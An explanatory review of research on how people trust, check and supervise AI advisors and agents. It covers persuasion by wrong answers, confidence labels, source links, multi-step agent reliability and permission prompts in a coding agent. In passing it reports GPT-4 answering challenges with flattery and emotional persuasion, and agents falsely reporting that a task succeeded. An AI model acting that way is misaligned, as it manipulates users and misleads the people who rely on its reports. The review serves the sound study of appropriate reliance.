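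Feedback can also make people more likely to accept an error. In the last conversation of the third experiment, the advisor was always wrong, so the 67% of students who followed the advisor with a good record all abandoned a correct answer. It was reasonable for them to trust an advisor more after it had been right four times, but the feedback had shown them how reliable it was overall without helping them recognize its first error.

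### Hints and human advisors

In the third experiment, one-line hints that stated the advisor's answer without reasons persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for conversations. A good record made hints more persuasive too, and on the researchers' main measure, the benefit was not clearly smaller than for conversations. Jones and colleagues think this fits a simple explanation in which people learn whether the advisor's answer is a good sign of the truth, and separately find its arguments persuasive. The experiment therefore doesn't show that talking to an AI builds a special kind of trust, but it suggests that arguments can partly make up for a bad record. Even with feedback, an always-wrong advisor persuaded 21% of people when it could argue and 6% when it couldn't.

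Unlike participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies of algorithm aversion, these participants did not turn to the human advisor after the AI made errors. An AI that was wrong half the time still persuaded about as many people as human advisors who were always right. Being wrong half the time lowered the AI's persuasion rate by 35 points and the humans' by only 6, but the AI had started from a much higher level.

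This experiment doesn't show that people trust an advisor more because it is an AI. Nobody told participants whether their advisor was a human or an AI, and those with a human advisor guessed which it was no better than chance. The two kinds of advisor also argued very differently. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and it rarely made false statements when defending a right answer. Human advisors made them in 35% of such conversations, claiming for example that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. People may have given human advisors little credit for being right because the advisors' reasons were so bad.

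### How much the experiments exaggerate

The percentages in these experiments are probably much higher than in ordinary use. The model was told to argue for false answers as persuasively as it could, whereas an agent that hallucinates usually has no such instructions and mixes its errors with many more correct answers. The researchers also chose questions that people often get wrong, and students' first answers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing between two options. The students weren't allowed to look anything up, and no participant earned more for being accurate.

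The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university, and the fourth had no group without feedback, so the evidence on what happens without feedback comes entirely from students. Everyone had five short conversations in one session, which is very different from using an agent for months. Feedback was either complete and immediate or absent, while in real life it is often late, partial or ambiguous. If an agent advises someone on a job application and they don't get the job, they can't easily tell whether the advice was bad.

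The finding that people didn't learn from a bad record without feedback is more reliable than the percentages, because it appeared both with questions people were unsure about and with questions they were almost certain about. It is also what we would expect if people mostly ask agents about things they don't already know.

### How accurate an agent seems to its user

A simple calculation illustrates how an agent can seem more accurate than it is. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that people judge an agent only by the errors they notice. If the agent is wrong in a share *e* of its answers and the user notices a share *n* of those errors, then the user experiences an error rate of

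e × n

If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and its user notices 20% of the errors, it seems to the user to be wrong 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of the time. If a newer agent is wrong only 5% of the time, but its errors are subtler and the user notices only 5% of them, it seems to be wrong 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate (e) | 10% | 5% |
| Share of errors noticed (n) | 20% | 5% |
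| Error rate the user experiences (e × n) | 2% | 0.25% |
| Gap between true and experienced rates | 8 points | 4.75 points |
| Share of errors that go unseen | 80% | 95% |
| Unseen errors in 1,000 answers | 80 | 47.5 |

The user's impression of the newer agent's error rate is closer to the truth in percentage points, but the user misses a larger share of its errors. Its true error rate is 20 times the rate the user notices, compared with 5 times for the older agent. Someone who asks ten questions a day would notice an error about every 5 days with the older agent and about every 40 days with the newer one.

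As in the earlier example of obvious and subtle errors, the user is still better off with the newer agent, but if they asked it about 68% more questions, it would produce as many unseen errors as the older one (80 ÷ 47.5 = 1.68). They could also lose the advantage without asking more questions, by trusting the agent with tasks in which an error does more harm. Both changes would seem reasonable to someone who almost never sees a mistake.

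Users can also think an answer is wrong when it is right. If they did this with 2% of right answers, the newer agent would seem to be wrong 2.15% of the time (0.25% + 2% × 95%), which is closer to its true error rate. But nearly nine in ten of the answers they thought were wrong would be right. As real errors become rarer and harder to notice, users' suspicions become less reliable for finding them.

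Real users don't weigh every error equally. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that an unconfirmed suspicion of error may hardly affect reliance, while Dietvorst and colleagues' suggest that confirmed errors can lead people to stop using a system that is still better than the alternative. If both apply to conversational agents, a user's trust could stay too high for months and then fall too far after one confirmed mistake.

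### Distrust in some situations but not others

In the winter of 2024–25, Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online, nearly all from Germany or Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who had used language models, about two thirds said they had come across hallucinations, and 14% weren't sure. "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected," one wrote. Among those who had come across hallucinations, 58% said poor content gave the errors away, so the hallucinations people remembered were probably the more obvious ones.

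When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of participants reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a significant loss. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead to trust that depends on the situation rather than to general distrust. One participant relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases, but would never trust it on important, complex matters they knew nothing about. Another now used it less as a source of information and had gone back to Google.

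Such cases show that people can limit their distrust to certain uses, but not how common this is. Only 11% described deliberately adjusting their trust to the situation, though more may do so without mentioning it in an open-ended answer. Nearly a third of respondents lost a significant amount of trust, which is more than a minor adjustment. The 49% whose trust hadn't changed could include both people who had always expected errors and people who had never noticed one.

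Some participants lost trust during the survey, when they saw its example of a hallucination. One wrote that the example had made them doubt every answer they had ever received from AI. Those answers were as accurate as before, but the person now knew they might have missed errors. This suggests that some people had trusted AI not only because they had good experiences with it, but also because they didn't know about hallucinations.

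Limiting distrust to certain tasks protects people only if those are the tasks where errors occur or matter. Some participants said they always checked ChatGPT's answers but admitted relying uncritically on its summaries. Illingworth found a summary that attributed an invented result to his own paper. People may regard summarizing as safe because the model is given the text, but someone who hasn't read the original can't easily notice a mistake.

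### Regaining trust after confident errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used small bets to study how trust recovers. Participants saw 60 questions with invented premises, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgment and then learned the outcome. The AI was normally right about 70% of the time, and its stated confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For one group, however, the answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong, with a stated confidence of 70% to 100%. After that, the AI behaved as it had at the start.

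People who had seen five confident errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents among those who hadn't. They also judged fewer answers correctly, 78% against 89%. Correct answers given with low confidence had a smaller negative effect. In a further comparison, the researchers varied the number of confident errors from one to nine. A single error had no statistically clear effect on bets, while five lowered them about as much as nine.

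After five errors, people bet no more on average in the last 20 questions than before. But their ability to judge which answers were right recovered, rising from 86% correct up to question 40 to 90% after it, and from 72% to 84% among those who had seen nine errors.

Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of a bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but participants were betting on their own judgment of whether it was right, and could bet ten cents that it was wrong. Smaller bets may therefore mean that people felt less able to tell when the AI was right. Some lasting caution was also reasonable, because participants couldn't know that the run of errors was over. The AI's normal right answers had a confidence of 45% to 85%, so the highest confidence anyone saw had come with wrong answers.

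Newer studies look at what an agent can do after an error. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false claim about nutrition or sleep, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot later corrected the claim. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it had corrected itself, compared with 4.76 after the web page and 4.79 after the expert chatbot.

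Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. Their design can't establish that, because they measured trustworthiness only at the end and didn't include a group where Drew made no error or a group where the error went uncorrected. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, and fallen least with self-correction. Still, the difference gives companies a reason to have a chatbot correct its own errors instead of leaving that to a help page.

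Apologies alone seem to restore less trust than evidence of improvement. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which no apology, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures, but evidence that the robot had improved raised trust above its starting level. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews studies in which robots that fixed their mistakes without asking regained more trust than robots that waited for permission. This may not apply to an agent with access to someone's email, where a fix made without permission could itself be a mistake.

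People may also react differently to different errors. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, separates hallucinations from other factual errors. About 18% of responses after hallucinations expressed distrust, compared with 9% after other factual errors. In another 20% of responses after hallucinations, people said their trust would depend on how the AI performed in future, compared with 12% after other factual errors. These people still need a way to find out how the AI performs.

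Self-correction tells users about errors they might have missed, but it also raises their trust, and a chatbot can correct only the errors that it or its developer detects. If it corrected one error in ten, users might take the correction as a sign that it catches its mistakes, and become less likely to notice the other nine. Giving people more right and wrong answers after the correction, and seeing which ones they accept, would be a better test than Sen and Lee's ratings.

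## When people check an answer and which cues help

Users have to find any errors that a chatbot doesn't correct. Checking takes time, though, and if most answers are right, most checks will find nothing. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of an error as the person estimates it, d is the chance that checking would expose the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of the check.

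Suppose an agent tells someone they can cancel a hotel booking for free. If that is wrong, they would lose $50. Reading the hotel's terms would expose the error 80% of the time and takes a few minutes, which they value at $1. If they think the agent is wrong 2% of the time, checking is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $50 = $0.80, which is less than $1, so they don't check. If the agent is in fact wrong 10% of the time, checking is worth $4, and they should have read the terms. Checking is worth the time when the error rate is above 2.5%.

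As in the earlier example of unnoticed errors, the user's decision not to check is reasonable given what they have seen. But over 1,000 such answers, they would save $1,000 worth of time and lose $4,000 to errors that checking would have caught.

Few people do this calculation before opening a web page, and it leaves some things out. A check can lead someone to reject a right answer, and exposing an error helps less if the person can't then find the right answer. Double-checking can also use up the hours that a tool saves, as Axios points out.

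The rule still helps show what a cue might change. A warning can raise p. A link to the hotel's terms can lower c, and a link that opens at the right clause can also raise d. If a cue raises p equally for every answer, people become more suspicious but no better at telling which answers to doubt. We therefore need to know a cue's effect on both right and wrong answers to judge it.

### Who checks

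In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 95% said they checked some answers but not all, while 39 people said they never checked and 14 said they always did. They most often looked for more information online or reviewed the sources the AI supplied. Asking the AI how confident it was was among the least common methods. When asked why they checked, 59% said they wanted accurate information for themselves, 52% wanted to be sure before passing it on, and 40% were testing how accurate the AI was. Only 39% mentioned important or high-stakes subjects, although under the rule, the size of the loss matters as much as the chance of an error.

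Surveys like this can't show whether people check the answers that need checking. Yazan and colleagues had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which pages they opened. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could ask the chatbot more, search the web or use another AI tool.

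Most of the 199 participants checked the chatbot's answers on ordinary websites (those other than chatbots and AI search summaries) either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people opened a website.

The money at stake doesn't explain this pattern. The bonus for accuracy was £0.10 per question, so by the rule almost nobody should have spent minutes looking things up. The people who always checked presumably had other reasons, such as curiosity or wanting to do the job properly, and a "Web Search" button below the chatbot encouraged them. Many people seem to follow a general habit instead of estimating the chance of error for each answer, which is understandable because a good estimate also takes effort.

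Yazan and colleagues found that trust was the best predictor of how people checked an answer. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources and more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot. "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it," one participant wrote. Participants rated their trust after the task, so what they found during it may have influenced their ratings.

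When people rated a question as hard for a chatbot, they were also more likely to open ordinary websites and less likely to accept the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This rating also came after the answer, so some people may have called a question hard because a website had contradicted the chatbot.

Opening more websites didn't make people more accurate. One likely reason is that Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which websites disagree. Their answer key gives Colombia as the country with the second-highest plant biodiversity, but a Wikipedia page listed more plant species for Venezuela, the chatbot's wrong answer. For questions like these, d is low however carefully someone searches. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

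Yazan and colleagues found that people who often consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. Using several AI tools may simply be a habit of people who are good at this kind of task, so the paper's suggestion to check answers this way is doubtful.

Knowing more about chatbots seemed to help. Participants who were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" didn't check more often, but they were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and not clearly worse when it was right. A warm tone didn't affect whether people checked. It increased agreement with wrong answers, which Yazan and colleagues stress, but their estimate for right answers is almost as large and just misses statistical significance. Warmth probably makes people agree more in general.

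### Checking during longer tasks

In ordinary work, people can check a text while they use it, without opening another page. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people as they worked with a language model to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarize a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the model's answers, such as wrong admission prices, and measured overreliance by how far these errors affected the finished work.

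In the travel task, people who relied on the model too much typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who relied on it less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the ranking task, those who relied on it too much went back to the model's answer for each item, while the others read the answer and then ranked the items themselves.

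Some of the more careful participants also spent time reading the task before turning to the model, a pattern that did not appear among those who relied on it too much. One said, "I had a rough outline in my mind." An outline makes checking easier because a person can compare the model's answer with what they expected, without looking anything up.

These are correlations that the researchers had to interpret. Their software sorted short stretches of activity into 154 groups, and they based their account mainly on 18 with especially high or low overreliance. Someone who knows little about Copenhagen might both paste more and miss more errors, in which case telling them to paste less wouldn't help. The researchers also set the time limits so that people would need the model's help to finish, which left less time for checking.

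Nine people in the ranking task seemed doubtful. They paused for a long time, typed and deleted text in the chat window, and then adopted the model's ranking. The researchers had instructed the model to give convincing reasons for its false ranking if anyone asked, so these participants were consulting a source that was set up to mislead them.

### Asking the chatbot whether it is sure

Challenging a chatbot is the quickest way to check its answer, taking only a few seconds. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, the study of Boston Consulting Group staff that Axios described, is by researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, consultants used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

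When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further questions, its tactics became more varied, with some replies presenting an error as minor, some giving precise-looking figures, and some using "we" as if the consultant and the model were partners.

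Walsh's account shows how the model responded to challenges, but not how often consultants gave in. The size of the study is also unclear. Walsh puts it at 72 consultants who tried to validate the output. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244, which may include consultants who didn't try.

Downes objects that the model was the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Both points are fair, because current models may respond to challenges differently, and a person who recommends a clothing brand and then defends the choice isn't necessarily doing anything wrong.

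Even so, challenging a chatbot is a useful check only if it backs down more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The check fails if the model always defends its answer or always gives way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models often changed their answer when a user challenged it or just asked the question again. A changed answer is at least a sign that something may be wrong, but the user still doesn't know which version to believe.

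Asking the chatbot takes very little time, but it may also be very unlikely to expose an error. If asking takes five cents' worth of time and exposes 1% of errors, then by the rule it is worthwhile in the hotel example only when the answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Asking could also do harm if the chatbot's confident defense of its answer discourages the user from reading the hotel's terms. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, and suggest that companies run a second AI system to criticize the first. Walsh mentions no test of either remedy, and a second system would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

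### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI's answers come with explanations or sources. They gave 308 people eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the web themselves, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right.

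| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources improved people's judgment, increasing acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

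Whether a product should show sources alone or add an explanation depends on how accurate the AI is. Sources alone protected people best from wrong answers, but people accepted more right answers when they also had an explanation. At the rates in the table, showing both sources and an explanation leads to more correct decisions once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. Most current agents easily exceed that on everyday questions. Sources alone could be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than accepting a right one does good.

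Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on sources in all four tasks that offered them. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, however, reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common ways people said they checked. The two groups faced different stakes, but the difference in results is a reason to be careful with what people say about their checking.

When the answer was wrong, people who opened at least one source still accepted it 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who opened none. If opening a source caused the whole difference, it exposed about a sixth of the errors that people would otherwise have accepted (12.8 ÷ 75.8 = 17%). That is far below the 80% in the hotel example. With d at 17%, a check in that example would be worth only about 85 cents even if the agent was wrong 10% of the time, so a well-informed user would be right to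 skip it.

The 17% is a rough figure, because people decided for themselves whether to click. They may have clicked when they already had doubts, which would make clicking look more useful than it was, or on the hardest questions, which would make it look less useful. Tasks took 2.1 minutes when people clicked, compared with 1.1 when they didn't.

Sources also affected people's confidence. When the answer was wrong and had no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final choice from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though only 32% of them chose correctly. Several participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible. Links can make an answer more convincing even to someone who doesn't open them, much as a confident tone can. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant ones might make people's judgment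 worse.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. A contradiction makes an answer very easy to check, because the reader needs only the answer itself and some simple arithmetic. People still accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one.

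The result comes from three questions, which may have differed from the others in ways besides the contradiction. None of the right answers contained contradictions, so the experiment didn't test whether a minor one would make people reject a right answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would help mainly with long answers, where people are more likely to miss them.

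### Confidence labels

Showing how confident an AI is could help people decide which answers to check. Warren and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Many of the screenshots showed high or low confidence, as a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer. The researchers paired each level of confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the confidence shown gave no information about which answers were right.

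People rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and another gave a starting dose five times too high. Confidence had a similar effect on ratings of right and wrong answers, so it didn't help people tell them apart.

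A confidence label given without regard to accuracy only changes how an answer feels, but accurate labels could still help. Because the effects of confidence and correctness added up in the experiment, labels that always matched the truth would have widened the gap between right and wrong answers from about 0.15 points to about 0.3. That is still a small gap, and no model can supply perfect labels, but the estimate fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that confidence wording helps people when it matches the model's own probabilities.

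After making these ratings, participants learned whether the answer was right. Trust then fell by 1.4 points on average if it was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right. It fell further when the chatbot had shown high confidence. The type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. A label adds nothing once people know the truth, so a company can't use labels to protect its reputation from errors that users discover.

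One problem with labels is that people interpret them differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young AI users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that." A high-confidence label would lead this person to check less, even if the percentage was accurate. Most interviewees preferred percentages to words, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust of any indicator.

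Some screenshots showed source icons, but these didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones any more than the confidence labels did. Participants couldn't open the icons, so the icons could only change their impressions. The experiment is therefore a poor test of sources and doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' more favorable result. It also measured how people rated a single answer, not what they would do with it.

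Blanchard and colleagues found no study that answered whether people are warier of some subjects than others. Warren and colleagues' results offer some evidence. People rated the medical answers as slightly less accurate than the gardening and physics answers, and trusted them less. However, there was only one question per subject, and the medical answer also told people to consult a professional, so the subject may not be the reason. Being warier of all medical answers also wouldn't, by itself, make people better at judging which ones are accurate.

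Highlighting individual passages is more precise than labelling a whole answer, but it has a similar problem. In an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's answer made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

### General warnings

The cheapest cue for a company to provide is a standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." It is the same under every answer, so people can't use it to decide which ones to check. At best it raises their estimate of how often the AI is wrong. In the hotel example, raising that estimate from 2% to 3% would be enough to make checking worthwhile, so a notice could help in principle. But 81% of Warren and colleagues' survey respondents said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the previous month, even if only rarely, so most users already know that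 AI can make mistakes.

A trial by Kıyak and colleagues supports this doubt. Medical students used ChatGPT to help them reach diagnoses, some with the standard warning and some without. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning made no difference to how students took ChatGPT's advice. Their summary doesn't separate good advice from bad, but the overall result gives no sign that the warning protected students from errors. Students who saw the warning could have relied less on bad advice only if they also relied more on good advice, by enough to cancel out the difference.

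In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues also review, drawing people's attention to sources made them more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of the specific false claims they read. A company that measured only skepticism would have considered this a success. Liao and Sundar's warning icon, another passive notice, also achieved little.

Telling people where an AI tends to fail seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. In the rule, this raises p for the answers most likely to be wrong and leaves it unchanged for the rest. For example, "This assistant often gets cancellation terms wrong" would give the hotel guest a reason to read the terms without making them doubt the address.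 But the company has to know where its assistant fails, and the notice will go out of date when the model changes.

### When the model does better without the person

These cues all help only if a person who checks and thinks will improve on the model's answer. Bean and colleagues tested language models as medical assistants for the general public, using ten clinical scenarios in which participants had to identify the condition and decide what to do about it. Blanchard and colleagues report that people with a model's help did worse on both tasks than the models did alone, and no better than people using their usual resources.

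People may be rejecting good advice, but there are other possible explanations. A model tested alone usually receives a full written description of the case. A person has to decide which symptoms to mention, and may leave out the one that matters. The model may then give a reasonable answer to an incomplete question. The person may also misunderstand a correct answer, or fail to pick it out when the model mentions several conditions.

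Cues about accuracy only help people decide whether to accept or reject an answer. They don't help someone who forgot to mention a stiff neck, and checking the reply against a medical website may not help either, since the reply can be correct for the symptoms the person gave. A model that asks about missing symptoms before it answers might help these users more than any label on the answer. To know how much more, we would need to see at which step the error occurred.

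The study also shows why a company can't tell from a model's test scores how well its users will do. Those scores measure the model's error rate when the question is complete and nobody has to interpret the answer. In an earlier experiment that Yazan and colleagues cite, people who answered medical questions with AI help checked less and did worse than people without it, even though they were free to use other sources. Access to a good model can therefore leave people no better off if it replaces sources they would have used more carefully.

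### Which cues make checking cheaper

Among the cues tested, working links and visible contradictions seem most likely to make an answer easier to check. Links give readers quick access to the evidence, and a contradiction is evidence within the answer itself. Explanations, warmth and untested confidence labels mainly change how an answer feels. So does a source icon that nobody opens, even if the source is excellent.

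Lowering the cost of checking has an advantage over warning people because it can work even if they underestimate how often the agent is wrong. In the hotel example, if checking costs 20 cents instead of $1, the break-even error rate falls from 2.5% to 0.5%. The user who thinks the agent is wrong only 2% of the time then has a reason to check, even if nobody persuades them that the true rate is 10%.

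Making a check cheaper works only if the check is still likely to expose errors. If it exposed only 17% of them, as opening a source may have done in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the break-even rate would be about 2.4% even at 20 cents, and the same user would still skip it. A link to the hotel website's front page might be that kind of check, since the user would have to find the terms and then the right clause.

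Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred to see the relevant excerpt from a source, because it would show them which part the answer came from. An excerpt saying that cancellations within seven days cost $50 would take a few seconds to read and would expose the error almost every time. The software should copy the excerpt directly from the hotel's page, because one written by the model could repeat the answer's error.

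There is little evidence yet on whether such displays change what people do. The PaperTrail experiment tested one but was too small to settle the question. A better test would give people a realistic mix of right and wrong answers and something to lose, then compare excerpts with plain links. It would need to record both which answers people accepted and whether they read the excerpts.

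## Errors when the agent acts instead of answering

A wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it, so the user has a chance to check it first. When an agent books a room, sends a message or changes a file, it acts on its own output, and the user may see nothing until the agent reports that the job is finished. The user therefore has to decide whether to rely on the agent when handing over the task, because a message may already have been sent by the time they can check it.

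### Four kinds of error

Suppose someone tells an agent, "Book a table for six near the office on Friday and let the team know." The task can go wrong in at least four ways.

| Error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood request | The user meant Friday of next week, but the agent books this Friday | A plan that states the date |
| False belief about the world | The agent uses the address of an office the company has left | A plan that states the address |
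| Wrong action | The agent has the right details but invites the whole company | A preview of the message and its recipients |
| False report of success | The booking page times out, but the agent reports a booking | The restaurant's own confirmation |

Hallucination can explain the false address and the false report, but an agent can misunderstand a request without saying anything false. In the first example, "I've booked a table for Friday" is true, and the user will probably read it as confirming what they meant. So agents that hallucinated less would still make some of these errors. A false report of success is especially harmful because it removes the user's reason to look for other errors.

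### Reliability over many steps

An agent has more chances to fail on a task with many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, a 50-step task has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of being completed without an error. If the agent corrects 90% of its errors, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the chance rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%.

| Steps in the task | All succeed, no repairs | All succeed, 90% of slips repaired |
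|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 81.9% |

Repairing nine in ten mistakes is therefore as good as making a tenth as many. But an agent can repair only the mistakes it detects. A booking site's error message shows that a step failed, but nothing on the site shows that the agent is using an office's old address. If the agent checks its work against that same address, it will find nothing wrong. So the mistakes that remain are likely to be hard for the user to notice too.

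An agent's steps aren't independent in practice, because one mistake often causes others. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of 50 steps each and gets 50 of the 5,000 steps wrong, or 1%. If the errors are independent, about 60 tasks have none. If each early mistake leads to ten wrong steps in the same task, the errors fall in only five tasks, and 95 have none. Multiplying the success rates of single steps would then greatly underestimate how many tasks the agent completes without errors, although each failed task would need more repair.

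Dependence can also make long tasks go worse than the formula predicts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became more erratic during long conversations in 2023 until Microsoft limited their length. If an agent's reliability is 99% per step on short tasks but 98% on long ones, its chance of completing 50 independent steps falls to 36%. The formula shows why long tasks need very reliable steps, but measuring how often an agent succeeds requires testing it on whole tasks.

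### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can still be a poor choice for a weekly job. If the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Another agent could have the same 90% average because it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. It would succeed eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks. Its user could also learn which tasks not to give it, which is impossible if failures are random. The difference matters for Nielsen's advice to extend an agent's authority gradually. An agent that fails at random one time in ten has a 43% chance of completing an eight-task trial without an error, so a perfect trial is fairly weak evidence for giving it more authority.

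Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently agents succeed, using 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They gave the agents 165 tasks that involved searching the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and 26 simulated requests to an airline's customer service. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made tools fail.

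They found that agents that could do a task often failed on some attempts. Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline requests and barely on the general tasks, and it lagged behind accuracy on both. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. That is a drawback of language as an interface, since a button works the same way for everyone.

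After a task, the researchers also asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. On the airline requests, newer models' confidence ratings generally separated successes from failures better. On the general tasks, the separation had not clearly improved, and it was worse for some of the newest models. It is therefore risky to rely on an agent's own assessment of its work instead of checking the result.

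The consistency scores need careful reading, though. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five scores 0.04 for consistency, but one that always fails scores 1, just like one that always succeeds. If a better model raises the success rate on a task from 0% to 80%, the consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36, although users are much better off. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

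The overall reliability score also counts whether an agent takes the same steps each time, which many users won't care about if the result is right. Most models already did well with broken tools and changed formats, so those parts of the score had little room to rise. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest. The finding that agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next is more useful to users than the slow rise in the overall score.

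### How people supervise agents

Users can catch an agent's errors before they happen by approving every action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user turned this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

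Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it next stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

It is plausible that experienced users catch more errors, but the figures don't show it. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, without needing to interrupt. An agent that doesn't wait for approval may also do more in each turn, which gives users more to interrupt. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up early.

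Agents can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking could prevent many misunderstandings, but only when the agent detects that a request is unclear.

There is stronger evidence that people approve actions without examining them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so approving them could be sensible. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, during each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

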